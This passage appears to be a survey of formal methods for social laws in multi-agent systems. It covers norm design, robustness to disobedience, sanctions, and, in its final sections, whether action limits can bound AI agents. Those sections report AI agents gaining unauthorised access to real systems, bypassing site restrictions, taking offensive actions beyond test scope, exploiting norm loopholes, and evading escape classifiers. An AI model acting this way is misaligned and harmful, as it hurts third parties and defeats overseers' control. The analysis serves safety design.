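where λᵢ(x) = x + Fᵢ(x)/fᵢ(x). The added term reflects the extra payment needed to make honest reporting worthwhile. The proofs assume that λᵢ never falls as x rises. For each prohibition, the agent receives the highest cost it could have reported without the designer dropping that prohibition. Its report therefore influences how many of its actions the law forbids, but not the price of each.

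Wu and colleagues prove that honesty is then each agent's best policy, that no honest agent expects to lose by taking part, and that no other mechanism with these properties gives the designer a higher expected profit. In their worked example, two agents share a storage unit and corrupt it if they write at the same time. Giving up an action costs agent 1 ten units and agent 2 fifteen. These are four of the eight laws they compare:

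| Law | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no prohibitions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| neither agent may write while the other has control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| the same, and agent 2 must write when it has control | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| the same, and both must write when they have control | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The table assumes that the designer knows the agents' costs. Suppose instead that the costs are private, that these four laws are the only candidates, and that all costs from 0 to 40 are equally likely, so that λᵢ(x) = 2x. The designer still chooses the second law. Agent 1 could have reported any cost up to 14 without changing this choice, and agent 2 any cost up to 19. The designer therefore pays 14 + 19 = 33 instead of 25 and keeps 57 instead of 65.

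Secrecy can also prevent a worthwhile law. If the true costs were 20 and 30, the second law would be worth 90 − 50 = 40, more than the 32 for no law. But the mechanism would count the costs as 100 and impose no prohibitions, leaving the storage open to corruption. It maximises the designer's expected profit rather than the benefit to everyone or safety.

### Who bears the restrictions

Counting prohibitions ignores how a law distributes them. The factories' law with three bans takes one day from each factory. Banning factory a from days 1 and 2 and factory b from day 3 also saves the fish with three bans, but it leaves factory a with one day and factory c with all three. Shi and Naumov point out that their algorithms also work if some bans weigh more than others. A designer would have to choose the weights, and could protect a factory with few alternatives by giving its bans more weight.

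To reduce the number of agents that have to negotiate, the 2011 paper by Wu and colleagues uses a standard that can concentrate the burden on fewer of them. A norm on a coalition is *compact* if it is effective and no norm on a smaller part of the coalition would be. For O₁, a compact norm can keep W away from the tunnel forever and leave E free. For O₃, the norm has to bind both trains, because neither can gain its guarantee by restricting only itself.

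Checking whether a norm is compact is co-NP-complete if the number of agents is fixed. Checking whether a coalition is as small as possible is DP-complete, where DP is the class of problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question. The NP question here is whether some norm on the coalition works, and the co-NP question is whether every norm on any smaller part of it fails.

Lifting a restriction on one agent can also leave another with fewer safe choices. In an example from Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose a or b, and both succeed unless the first chooses b and the second chooses a. If the law forbids the first agent from choosing b, the second can safely choose either action. Lifting the ban gives the first agent another option, but the second can then rely only on b. The law with the ban is not minimal, so Fitoussi and Tennenholtz define *minimally preserving* laws,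 which the designer cannot relax without spoiling a plan that guarantees some agent's goals under the existing law. The law with the ban is minimally preserving.

Treating all agents alike does not always solve the problem either. In Shi and Naumov's model, a ban on an action applies to every agent that has it. If two agents must avoid choosing the same side of a coin, the only law that works bans both heads and tails for both of them. A similar difficulty arises with the trains, though a norm with memory can at least divide the burden between them by making them take turns.

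## What happens when agents disobey

A game model that omits the forbidden actions describes the real system correctly if the system makes those actions impossible or if every agent obeys. Otherwise, a law that is effective in the model can fail in the real system.

### Regimentation and sanctions

Alechina and colleagues contrast regimentation, which makes violations impossible, with *enforcement*, which leaves agents able to break a norm but imposes a sanction when they do, such as a fine or social disapproval. A railway can regiment the rule that passengers need a ticket by installing gates, or enforce it by sending inspectors through the trains. Deleting the action "travel without a ticket" describes the railway with gates, but it describes the one with inspectors only if no passenger ever travels without a ticket.

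In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre use game theory to distinguish these ways of securing compliance. In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) separate choosing a law from choosing the control system that enforces it. They find that choosing the control system raises new computational problems, and they also consider controllers that cannot observe everything.

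In their paper on robust normative systems, Ågotnes and colleagues note that agents may disobey because a lost message left them unaware of the rules, because they do better by breaking them, or because they behave irrationally, as a computer virus might. Incentives can influence a self-interested agent but not the virus. Penalties work only if someone detects the violation and can reach the violator, which is difficult on a network that crosses national borders. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore ask how much disobedience a law can withstand, whatever the cause.

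### Whose obedience a law needs

Let β_C be the part of a norm β that binds the agents in C. If the members of C obey and nobody else does, the system behaves like S†β_C. For a given norm and objective, a coalition C is

- *sufficient* if the objective is true whenever all members of C obey, whether or not others do;
- *necessary* if the objective is false whenever any member of C disobeys.

Ågotnes and colleagues define these terms for systems in which one agent acts at a time, but the definitions apply to any game model. For example, suppose the law *west* lets the westbound train W go first if both trains are waiting, and the objective O₁ is that the trains never crash. If only the eastbound train E obeys, the trains cannot crash, because E stays out of the tunnel while W is inside or both are waiting, and whenever E is in the tunnel it leaves at the next step. The trains can crash if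 only W obeys, because W has to enter when both are waiting and E may enter too. E's obedience is therefore necessary and sufficient for O₁.

The paper's main example is the conference at which four researchers take turns to use one printer, two scanners and three computers, and each should hold a full set of devices again and again. Their needs differ:

| Researcher | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
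| a | printer, computer |
| b | printer, scanner |
| c | scanner, computer |
| d | scanner |

Under the norm, a researcher who has all the devices they need must release them all on their next turn. Some basic rules, such as taking only needed devices and only one at a time, apply to everyone, including those who break the norm. The repair by Kaźmierczak and colleagues requires researchers to keep the devices they have until their set is complete. If this requirement is also one of the basic rules, the paper's claims about who has to obey the norm are correct.

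If a disobeys, a can keep the printer forever, so that b never gets it. If b disobeys, b can do the same to a. The coalition {a, b} is therefore necessary. It is not sufficient, because c and d can each keep a scanner forever and leave none for b. If c also obeys, c keeps releasing a scanner that b can use, even if d never gives up the other one. The same holds if d obeys instead of c, so {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are both sufficient.

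Agents a and b, who belong to both of these coalitions, form the largest necessary coalition. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that for every universal objective, the largest necessary coalition consists of the agents who belong to all sufficient coalitions.

### How many agents can disobey

A designer may know roughly how many agents will disobey without knowing which ones. A norm is *k-sufficient* if the objective is true whenever at least k agents obey, whoever they are. Its *resilience* is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without making the objective false.

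At the conference, the resilience is 0 because researcher a alone can ruin the outcome. If a leaves, the resilience rises to 1. Only b then needs the printer, so only the scanners are scarce, and if one researcher hoards a scanner, the remaining two can share the other. Ågotnes and colleagues also consider a version in which all four researchers need only a computer. The resilience is then 2, because if two researchers hoard computers, the other two can share the one that is left. The norm is the same in all three cases, so its resilience depends on how scarce the devices are.

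Some systems need a more detailed description than a number or a list of agents. In another of the paper's examples, a plant does not overheat as long as at least one sensor works, together with either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown. Ågotnes and colleagues introduce a logic, Norm Compliance CTL, in which [P]φ means that φ is true whenever the set of agents that obey satisfies the condition P. The formula

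[P]φ ∧ [¬P]¬φ

then means that P describes exactly the sets of agents whose obedience secures φ.

Resilience can conflict with keeping prohibitions few. Ågotnes and colleagues observe that every agent bound by a minimal norm is necessary. If one of them disobeys, only part of the norm is followed, and by the definition of minimality no part is effective on its own. A minimal norm that forbids anything therefore has resilience 0.

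Resilience can also conflict with progress. Suppose a norm lets a waiting train enter the tunnel only if the other train is away, and requires a train in the tunnel to leave at once. One obedient train is enough to prevent a crash, so the norm has resilience 1 for O₁. But if both trains obey and arrive at the entrance together, they wait forever. For O₃, which also requires that each train be able to keep moving, every effective norm has resilience 0, because a train that ignores the norm can park in the tunnel.

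### When more obedience does harm

If the objective is universal, having more agents obey cannot make it fail, because obedience only removes possible runs. A program can therefore check in polynomial time that C is sufficient by testing only the case in which C obeys and everyone else disobeys.

An existential objective may be true only because some agent disobeys. In the paper's example, the designer wants it to be possible that agent b never gets a full set of devices. This is true if only b obeys, since agent a can keep the printer, but false if a and c obey too. This objective is strange, but a reasonable designer might want it to remain possible for agent a to keep the printer indefinitely for a long job, which a's obedience would rule out.

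Strategic prohibitions can fail in the same way. Suppose both trains are waiting and the law is *west*:

| Who obeys | Can E force a crash at the next step? | Can a crash happen at the next step? |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | no | yes |
| only E | no | no |
| only W | yes | yes |
| both | no | no |

If only W obeys, the effect is the same as if the designer had adopted only W's half of the law. W has to enter, so E can force a crash.

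For objectives in general, a program may have to consider every set of agents that might obey in addition to C. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that checking sufficiency is co-NP-complete. Their proof turns a formula of propositional logic into a system with one agent for each variable xᵢ. The norm forbids that agent to take a certain step, and some run reaches a state where xᵢ is true if and only if the agent disobeys. Each set of disobedient agents therefore corresponds to an assignment of truth values. The objective is the original formula with each xᵢ replaced by "some run reaches xᵢ", so it holds no matter which agents obey if and only if the formula is true under every assignment. Checking whether a coalition is necessary, or whether a norm is k-sufficient, is also co-NP-complete.

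A designer who trusts a particular coalition C can look for a norm that makes C sufficient, meaning that the objective holds for every set of obeying agents that includes C. Deciding whether *there is* a norm that works *for every* such set is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For universal objectives, it is enough to check the case where only C obeys, so the problem is in NP. The designer can then search only norms that bind C, since requirements on other agents don't affect that check.

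### Lawful agents among lawless ones

ATL can describe what coalitions can do in a population of lawful and lawless agents. The designer deletes only the actions forbidden to the lawful agents and evaluates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ in the resulting model, where A may contain lawful agents, lawless agents or both. The table for the two waiting trains shows the result of applying this method to E.

Suppose coalition A can force some fixed temporal goal without a law, and every member of A ignores the law once it is introduced. Under the earlier rule about whose actions a law removes, the law then restricts only agents outside A, which never reduces what A can force. So *no law can take an ability away from a coalition whose members all disobey*. If a strategic prohibition on A is false without a law, every sufficient coalition must therefore include at least one member of A. The designer has to regiment the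 norm for at least one member of A or give at least one of them a reason to obey.

Another approach keeps all the actions in the model and adds a proposition lawfulᵢ, which is true as long as agent i has not broken the law. Formulas can then mention obedience directly. For example, the ATL\* formula

⟨⟨E⟩⟩(□lawful_W → ◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W))

means that E has a strategy that gets it into the tunnel while W is outside, provided that W never breaks the law. Deleting W's forbidden actions gives the same answer for this question, but it cannot describe what happens after a violation, because the reduced model contains none. With the labels, a designer can ask whether E can still keep the system safe once W has broken the law. In the train example it can, provided that the trains have not already crashed.

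### Obedience as a choice

Robustness results allow for disobedience for any reason, whereas *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats it as a decision. Each agent has a list of goals, written as CTL formulas, in increasing order of importance. The value of a system to an agent is the position on this list of the most important goal that the system guarantees. Before the system starts, each agent chooses whether to obey the norm. Its payoff is the value to it of the resulting system minus the value of the system without the norm.

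In their example, two agents want the same resource, and whoever has it can keep it or hand it over. Either agent may have it at the start. These are the goals on each agent's list that matter here:

- Level 4: whatever has happened so far, it remains possible that I will get the resource.
- Level 6: I am certain to get the resource again and again.
- Level 7: in addition, I can keep it for good once I have it.

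Without a norm, each agent is at level 4, because the other might keep the resource forever. The norm forbids both agents to keep it, so they have to pass it back and forth. If both obey, both rise to level 6. If only agent 1 obeys, agent 2 rises to level 7 and agent 1 stays at level 4. In each cell of the table, agent 1's payoff comes first:

| | Agent 2 obeys | Agent 2 disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 obeys | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
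| Agent 1 disobeys | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in the paper fit the wording of level 7 given above, but not the formula the paper prints. That formula requires that an agent be able to have the resource permanently from *every* point onwards, including points where the other agent has it, which is impossible. Under that formula, the lone disobedient agent would be at level 6 and have no reason to disobey.

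Both agents are better off when both obey than when both disobey, a property that Ågotnes and colleagues call *individual rationality*. But if agent 2 obeys, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by disobeying, and vice versa. Mutual obedience is therefore not a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The other three cells of the table are equilibria. In two of them, only one agent obeys, and it gains nothing whether it obeys or disobeys.

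A program can check in polynomial time whether obedience is an equilibrium for a given norm, by comparing each agent's payoff when everyone obeys with its payoff when it alone disobeys. Deciding whether there is a norm that forbids something and makes obedience an equilibrium is NP-complete, even for two agents. The norm has to forbid something because a norm without prohibitions would always qualify. Finding an individually rational norm is also NP-complete, even for a single agent.

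A norm can pass the equilibrium test and still be bad. Under the norm that obliges only agent 1 to hand over the resource, agent 1 is at level 4 whether it obeys or not, so obedience is an equilibrium, but only agent 2 benefits. If the norm instead forbids agent 1 ever to hand it over, agent 1 strictly prefers to obey, but agent 2 may never get the resource. The test shows only that a norm is stable, so the designer still has to check it against an objective, which takes one more run of the model checker.

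### Changing the choice with sanctions

A fine can make general obedience stable. Suppose the payoffs in the table are sums of money, and an agent that breaks the norm pays a fine f with probability p. An agent that disobeys while the other obeys then expects 3 − pf instead of 3, so obedience is better if pf is greater than 1. Obedience is also better if the other agent disobeys, since 0 is more than −pf. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the designer needs a fine of more than 10.

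*Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) develops a general theory of such measures. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested behaviour leads to a desired result. Bulling and Dastani add norms and sanctions to the game model and describe the agents' preferences in linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses the temporal operators of ATL to describe a single run. They ask whether given norms and sanctions produce the desired behaviour when the agents play a Nash equilibrium, and whether any norms and sanctions would. These problems lie on the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP.

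The desired behaviour can depend on the agents' preferences. In their earlier *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design* (2011), Bulling and Dastani use a function that assigns a set of acceptable runs to each combination of preferences. The designer looks for norms and sanctions that keep rational agents within the acceptable runs, whichever preferences they have.

The 2011 paper also distinguishes deleted actions from sanctions, which change the state of the system and may make new actions available. For example, towing an illegally parked car can open a street that was blocked. A norm that only deletes actions is guaranteed to preserve every universal property because deletion never adds a run. A sanction can add runs, so the designer has to check existing safety properties again, since the tow truck might, for example, block an ambulance.

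Sanctions also require a person or program to watch for violations, and that inspector needs a reason to do so. If everyone obeyed, inspectors who earned money only from the violations they found would earn nothing. They would stop looking, and agents would again benefit from breaking the rules.

### Norms that rely on the agents' goals

*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli 2019) combines regimentation with assumptions about what agents want. Its norms have memory and disable actions, so agents cannot break them. Each agent has one LTL goal, and the designer's objective only has to hold when the agents play a Nash equilibrium. A run may therefore violate the objective if some agent would have a reason to deviate from it.

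In one example, two agents exchange files through a server. Each wants to receive data from the other infinitely often, and data arrives one step after the other agent uploads it. The designer wants to prevent simultaneous downloads, which would overload the system. Without a norm, the agents avoid this in one equilibrium by taking turns to upload. In another, both upload at every step, so both downloads happen at once. A norm that blocks one agent's uploads on odd steps and the other's on even steps prevents simultaneous downloads in every equilibrium.

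The norm does not ensure that the agents share anything. If neither ever uploads, neither can reach its own goal by starting to upload, since an upload helps only the other agent. Mutual inactivity is therefore an equilibrium with or without the norm. It satisfies the designer's objective but is unhelpful, like keeping the trains safe by banning all movement.

Perelli distinguishes norms that make the objective true in *some* equilibrium from norms that make it true in *every* equilibrium. If the designer may switch off only certain actions, deciding whether a norm of the first kind exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, and deciding whether one of the second kind exists is in 3EXPTIME. If the designer may switch off any action, both problems are PSPACE-complete, because the designer needs only to find one run that satisfies the objective and can then force the agents to follow it. Such a norm, called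 a dictatorship, leaves each agent a single strategy, so the result is automatically an equilibrium.

Since such norms are extreme, Perelli also looks for norms that need fewer resources. In one version, the designer spends resources once for each action that the norm can switch off, and tries to minimize the total. In another, each time the norm switches off an action, it uses energy from a limited store, which a generator refills at a constant rate. These additions do not change the complexity bounds.

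### What the designer has to know about the agents

The approaches differ most in what they assume about the agents' goals:

| Approach | Assumption about goals | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Regimentation | none | a way to make forbidden actions impossible |
| Robustness | none | agents known to be reliable, or a limit on how many disobey |
| Compliance games | a ranked list of goals for each agent | agents decide before the start whether to obey |
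| Sanctions (Bulling and Dastani) | preferences over runs for each agent | a way to observe violations and impose penalties |
| Equilibrium norms (Perelli) | one goal for each agent, and play in equilibrium | a way to make forbidden actions impossible |

Approaches that use goals can allow agents more freedom, but their guarantees fail if the designer is wrong about what an agent wants. They also rely on Nash equilibrium, which only ensures that no agent can gain by deviating alone, so two agents may still gain by breaking a norm together. Perelli leaves equilibria that also rule out such joint gains to future work.

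If regimenting a norm for everyone is too expensive, a designer can also combine regimentation with robustness by finding a small sufficient coalition and regimenting the norm only for its members. Under *west*, an automatic control that makes the eastbound train wait at the entrance and leave the tunnel on time is enough to prevent a crash, whatever the westbound driver does.

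## Whether action limits can bound what an AI agent is able to do

An automatic control that holds a train at the tunnel entrance works whether the driver is careful, careless or malicious. A typical AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run programs, send messages and fill in web forms. Its developers shape it through training, but they cannot simply inspect it afterwards to see what goals it has acquired. They would therefore benefit greatly from a limit on its actions that, like the train control, works whatever its goals are.

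### Capability control and motivation selection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted proposals for keeping powerful AI systems safe into two groups. *Capability control* limits what a system can do, for example by confining it to a computer without a network connection. *Motivation selection* shapes the system's goals, for example so that it avoids doing harm.

Regimentation, which makes forbidden actions impossible, is capability control. Sanctions are harder to classify. Bostrom counts incentives as capability control, but a reward or a fine, unlike the deletion of an action, influences a system only if the designer is right about the system's goals.

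### From a norm to a bounded ability

Suppose a developer wants to make sure that a coalition A of AI agents cannot bring about a harmful outcome φ. The theory of social laws suggests an argument with four premises:

1. The game model lists every action that could help to bring about φ.
2. The developer regiments the norm, so no agent can take a forbidden action.
3. A model checker confirms the strategic prohibition ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ under the norm, in every reachable state where φ has not yet happened.
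4. A includes everyone who might cooperate in bringing about φ.

If all four are true, nobody who might try to force φ is able to, whatever they want.

An agent's goals don't matter to the argument because ATL defines ability in terms of the strategies available to the agent, whatever it wants. The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ranges over every strategy, or rule for acting, that the model allows. The prohibition means that each of these strategies can fail to bring about φ, including those the agent would never choose. Alechina and colleagues write that agents should lack the freedom to bring about such an outcome "even if they wish to".

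The conclusion also holds if an agent's goals change. An agent that is helpful until it receives a certain message and hostile afterwards is following a strategy with memory, which the check already covers. A more intelligent agent may find a better strategy, but as long as its actions stay the same, the check has already considered that strategy. Assuming that the agents have full information is also conservative, because ignorance can only reduce what they can force.

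The argument is valid, so any weakness lies in its premises. In the game models of Alechina and colleagues, one function lists the actions each agent is capable of in each state, and another lists the actions that norms make illegal. An agent may choose any action it is capable of that is not illegal. A model checker takes both functions as given, so it cannot verify that the list of capabilities is complete or that agents in the real system are unable to take illegal actions.

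### Actions missing from the model

If the model omits an action, it also omits every strategy that uses the action, so the prohibition may hold in the model but fail in reality. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the designers of a test did not account for an action available to the agent. An outside partner had designed the tests for Claude, Anthropic's language model, as simulations without internet access. A misconfiguration left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

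Even afterwards, it was hard to tell which runs had included the missing action. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search had missed other transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

A designer can also block one route to an outcome and overlook another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, sometimes on government websites. All of these cases had minimal real-world impact.

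The designer does not need an exact list of actions. Overestimating what the members of A can do is safe, because extra actions can only add to what A can force, but overestimating what the other agents can do is dangerous. Suppose the model gives a human overseer the action "shut down", but nobody is watching at night. If the prohibition is true in the model only because the overseer could intervene, it is false at night.

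Underestimating the outsiders can also be unsafe. An outsider might do something the model omits, such as giving the agent a password, and take the system to a state that the check did not cover. The designer can deal with both errors by keeping two lists of the outsiders' actions. The first contains everything they might be able to do, and the designer uses it to compute which states the system can reach. The second contains only what they can certainly do, and the designer uses it to check the prohibition in each of those states. If the prohibition passes this check and the model describes the effects of the actions correctly, the prohibition also holds in the real system.

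The effects of actions are hard to model when an agent can write programs. A modeller cannot list every possible program, and will probably use a single action, "run a program", whose result depends on an extra agent called the environment. The agent picks the program, so it may well be able to force harm. The check misses this if the environment is outside A, because the environment might choose a harmless result. Adding the environment to A corrects this, because the check then covers the worst case for everything the model leaves undetermined.

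Ordinary ATL also cannot express that granting an agent one more action would give it a dangerous ability. Galimullin and colleagues prove this with two small models of a single agent. The first model has one state, where p is true, and the agent's two actions, α and β, both leave it there. The second model adds a state where p is false. In this model the agent can perform only α, which again changes nothing, but β would take it to the added state. Every ATL formula has the same truth value in the two starting states, since in both models the agent stays where p is true. Once the designer grants β, the agent can make p false in the second model but not in the first.

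Their logic of granted actions can detect the difference. If a designer suspects that agent a might acquire an action α, the formula

[true : α → a]⁺ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ

is true if the prohibition would survive. The smallest number of grants that breaks the prohibition could serve as a safety margin. However, the model has to contain the effects of α in advance, so the test covers only those actions that someone has thought of.

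### Forbidden actions that remain possible

An instruction in an agent's prompt is a norm that the agent may or may not obey. The same is true of norms that agents apply to themselves. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes teams of language-model agents whose obligations, prohibitions and permissions are written as explicit rules. Each agent checks its goals and plans against the rules and monitors its own actions for violations. In one example, a coding agent accidentally logs users' internet addresses, detects the violation and deletes the data. The proposal aims to make agents obey norms more reliably, but experiments on the norms are still to come, and it would not protect against an agent whose self-checks fail.

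An agent can also comply with the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The agents studied learn from rewards under a supervising program that decides whether a norm applies in the current situation. In some test settings, the agent creates the circumstances that suspend the norm.

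An ATL check can show a designer a loophole that a monitor for rule violations would miss, and can do so before the agent uses it. Suppose a purchasing agent may not spend more than $100 unless someone has declared an emergency. If the agent can declare one itself, it can then spend $5,000 without breaking any rule, so the monitor reports nothing. But the formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇overspend, which is true only if the agent has no strategy that guarantees it eventually overspends, is false because the agent can declare an emergency and then spend.

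Regimentation also depends on what the enforcing program can observe. If it cannot distinguish two states, it must either forbid an action in both or allow it in both. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* that language models often write workplace rules that read well but rely on records nobody keeps. For example, a model might write a restaurant attendance policy that requires a tracking system that does not exist. Their method uses the available records to settle a rule's scope, trigger, requirement, evidence and procedure before writing the text. It raised the average quality score, judged mainly by another language model, from 68.8% to 81.0%. Someone still has to enforce even the better rules, because they only state what should happen.

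Real enforcement is often probabilistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts by a model to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose such a classifier misses one attempt in a hundred. An agent that could keep trying would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Ending the task after the first detection reduces the chance to 1% per task. This calculation assumes that the misses are random, but a capable agent might learn which attempts the classifier misses.

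An ATL model would hide this weakness if the classifier were modelled as a separate player that may or may not block an attempt. In that model, the agent "cannot force" an escape even if the classifier misses 99 attempts in 100. The modeller should treat an action as forbidden only if the system always blocks it, and as available otherwise.

The more reliable method is to remove the action itself. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent without a connection needs no rule about how to use it, but these evaluations can no longer measure how Claude behaves on live websites.

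### Harm without a guarantee

Harm that no agent can force may still occur by chance, as in the example of the two robots choosing between aisles. Repeated attempts can make that harm almost certain.

Suppose a lock accepts a four-digit code that changes after every attempt, and an agent may guess as often as it likes. For any fixed way of guessing, there is a sequence of codes that avoids every guess. The prohibition ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇open, meaning that the agent cannot force the lock open, is therefore true for as long as the lock stays closed. But if the agent guesses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, however the lock picks its codes. The chance that the agent has opened the lock is 63% after 10,000 attempts and more than 99% after 50,000. An agent that keeps guessing at random will almost certainly open the lock, even though a model checker would correctly find that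 the prohibition holds.

The designer can respond by choosing a stronger objective. In the table, B is a group outside A, such as the human overseers, and each objective implies the one above it.

| Objective | How φ could still happen |
|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ: A cannot force φ | by luck, by persistence or with help from outsiders |
| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩□¬φ: B can prevent φ | if B makes a mistake or fails to act |
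| ⟨⟨⟩⟩□¬φ: φ never happens | only if the model is wrong or an agent breaks the norm |

The middle objective, ⟨⟨lock⟩⟩□¬open, is false because the lock has no way of choosing codes that is certain to avoid every guess. For AI agents, the corresponding requirement would be that the overseers have a strategy that always prevents the harm, whatever the agents do. The agents could not get past such a strategy by luck, but the overseers would have to know it and carry it out in time.

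Forbidding φ on every run is safest and makes the choice of coalition irrelevant. It is also the most restrictive option, since the norm has to exclude every joint action that could lead to harm, including those that would occur only by an unlikely coincidence.

Probabilistic versions of ATL offer an intermediate solution. They can express that A has no strategy that brings about φ with a probability of, say, 0.1% or more. If the lock's codes are random, a dynamic norm that allows only three guesses meets this objective, because the agent has about a 0.03% chance of succeeding. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies probabilistic ATL to rockets.

 

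The vehicles in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* obey known physics, which helps engineers estimate the probabilities. They would find it much harder to estimate how likely a stranger is to answer an AI agent's email, or how likely an unfamiliar website is to have a security flaw.

### Agents that help one another

The limit of three guesses applies to each agent. If a developer runs a thousand copies of the agent and each makes three random guesses at such a lock, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, even if the copies don't communicate.

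Agents can achieve more when they communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and together reached milestones none could have reached alone. A separate prohibition for each agent, ¬⟨⟨aᵢ⟩⟩◇φ, would not have covered this, because a group can have abilities that none of its members has.

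A single check on the whole group covers every smaller group. A designer who prefers to assume that at most five of fifty agents would ever cooperate has 2,118,760 groups of five to check, while checking all fifty together takes one formula. However, the formula for all fifty is more likely to be false, and the norm then has to forbid more actions to make it true.

ATL gives a coalition a joint strategy without modeling how its members agreed on it. A developer who puts all the copies in A therefore does not have to rely on keeping them isolated. This caution is not always necessary. Anthropic found that each of the four incidents with misconfigured tests involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents.

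Deciding which people belong in A is harder. Someone who clicks a link at an agent's request may contribute the missing action without sharing or even knowing the agent's goal, so "might cooperate" has to include people who would help by mistake. As the developer adds users, contractors and strangers on the internet, A approaches the coalition of all agents, and the prohibition becomes a requirement that φ never happens.

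### Shields and tool-use policies

The practical technique most similar to a regimented norm is the *shield*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a second program that prevents the learner from taking unsafe actions, either by offering it only safe ones or by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The learner can choose freely among the remaining actions to pursue its reward.

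Computing a shield uses the same backward calculation as ATL model checking. Take the eastbound train E, and suppose nobody controls the westbound train W. E can avoid a crash on its own from any of the eight crash-free states, so the shield permits an action only if it leads to one of them whatever W does. It forbids E three things:

- moving when both trains are waiting;
- moving when E is waiting and W is in the tunnel;
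- idling in the tunnel when W is waiting.

These limits make a crash impossible, even if W's driver is reckless and E's driver wants a collision. But they also delay E. When both trains are waiting, the shield holds E back in case W enters. If W enters on only one such occasion in a hundred, the shield prevents one crash and blocks 99 safe entries. If W stays at the entrance forever, E never gets through.

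For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is a program that checks every tool call against a policy. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents such a system, CaMeL, designed to stop hidden instructions in emails or web pages from hijacking an agent. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another reads the emails and web pages but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the policy before every tool call. For example, a policy might allow a document to be sent only to people who already have access to it.

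The record of where data came from works like the memory of a dynamic norm, because whether a tool call is legal can depend on what happened earlier. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that read untrusted data, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for a system without them. CaMeL stops hidden instructions from changing which tools the agent uses, but it relies on the model that writes the program being trustworthy. If that model had harmful aims, the policy would stop only plans that need a forbidden call.

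Neither method uses ATL, and there seems to be no published case of applying ATL norms to language-model agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) comes close. It describes model checking against ATL as well established for older kinds of software agents, but reports no known work that uses such verification to check that language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its own system checks individual messages while the agents negotiate, because proving properties of all possible states would be too slow for live use.

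Monitoring of this kind cannot replace a strategic prohibition, because a monitor checks only one run, while the prohibition covers every strategy the agents could have followed. An agent could complete a thousand negotiations harmlessly and still have been able to cause harm in each of them.

Language models may still help developers write objectives in the logic. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses them to turn plain language into formulas about what agents can achieve. But a developer would also need a game model of the agent and its surroundings, and no such model could list every state for an agent that browses the web.

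### The case for shaping goals as well

Bostrom regarded capability control as, at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure. One reason to agree is that many useful abilities are also dangerous. A security tester must be able to break into computers, and an assistant that can send an important message can also send a damaging one. The designer can remove the harmful use and keep the useful one only if the model distinguishes them, and the difference may lie in the content of a message or the intention behind it.

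When an action has to remain available, much can depend on the agent's dispositions, as a test by the UK AI Security Institute shows. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and deliberately left internet access open. The model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A game model of the test would give the agent the same abilities in every run, so ATL cannot express the difference between those nine runs and the others. The institute no longer leaves internet access open by default, which removes the ability to go online from all runs.

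Dispositions also determine how hard an agent tests its limits. An agent that stops at a restriction will rarely discover that the designer overlooked another route. After the incidents in the misconfigured tests, Anthropic edited one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its targets were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm, but the model would still have been willing to act. Dispositions limited the damage too, because the models never pursued anything beyond the exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task.

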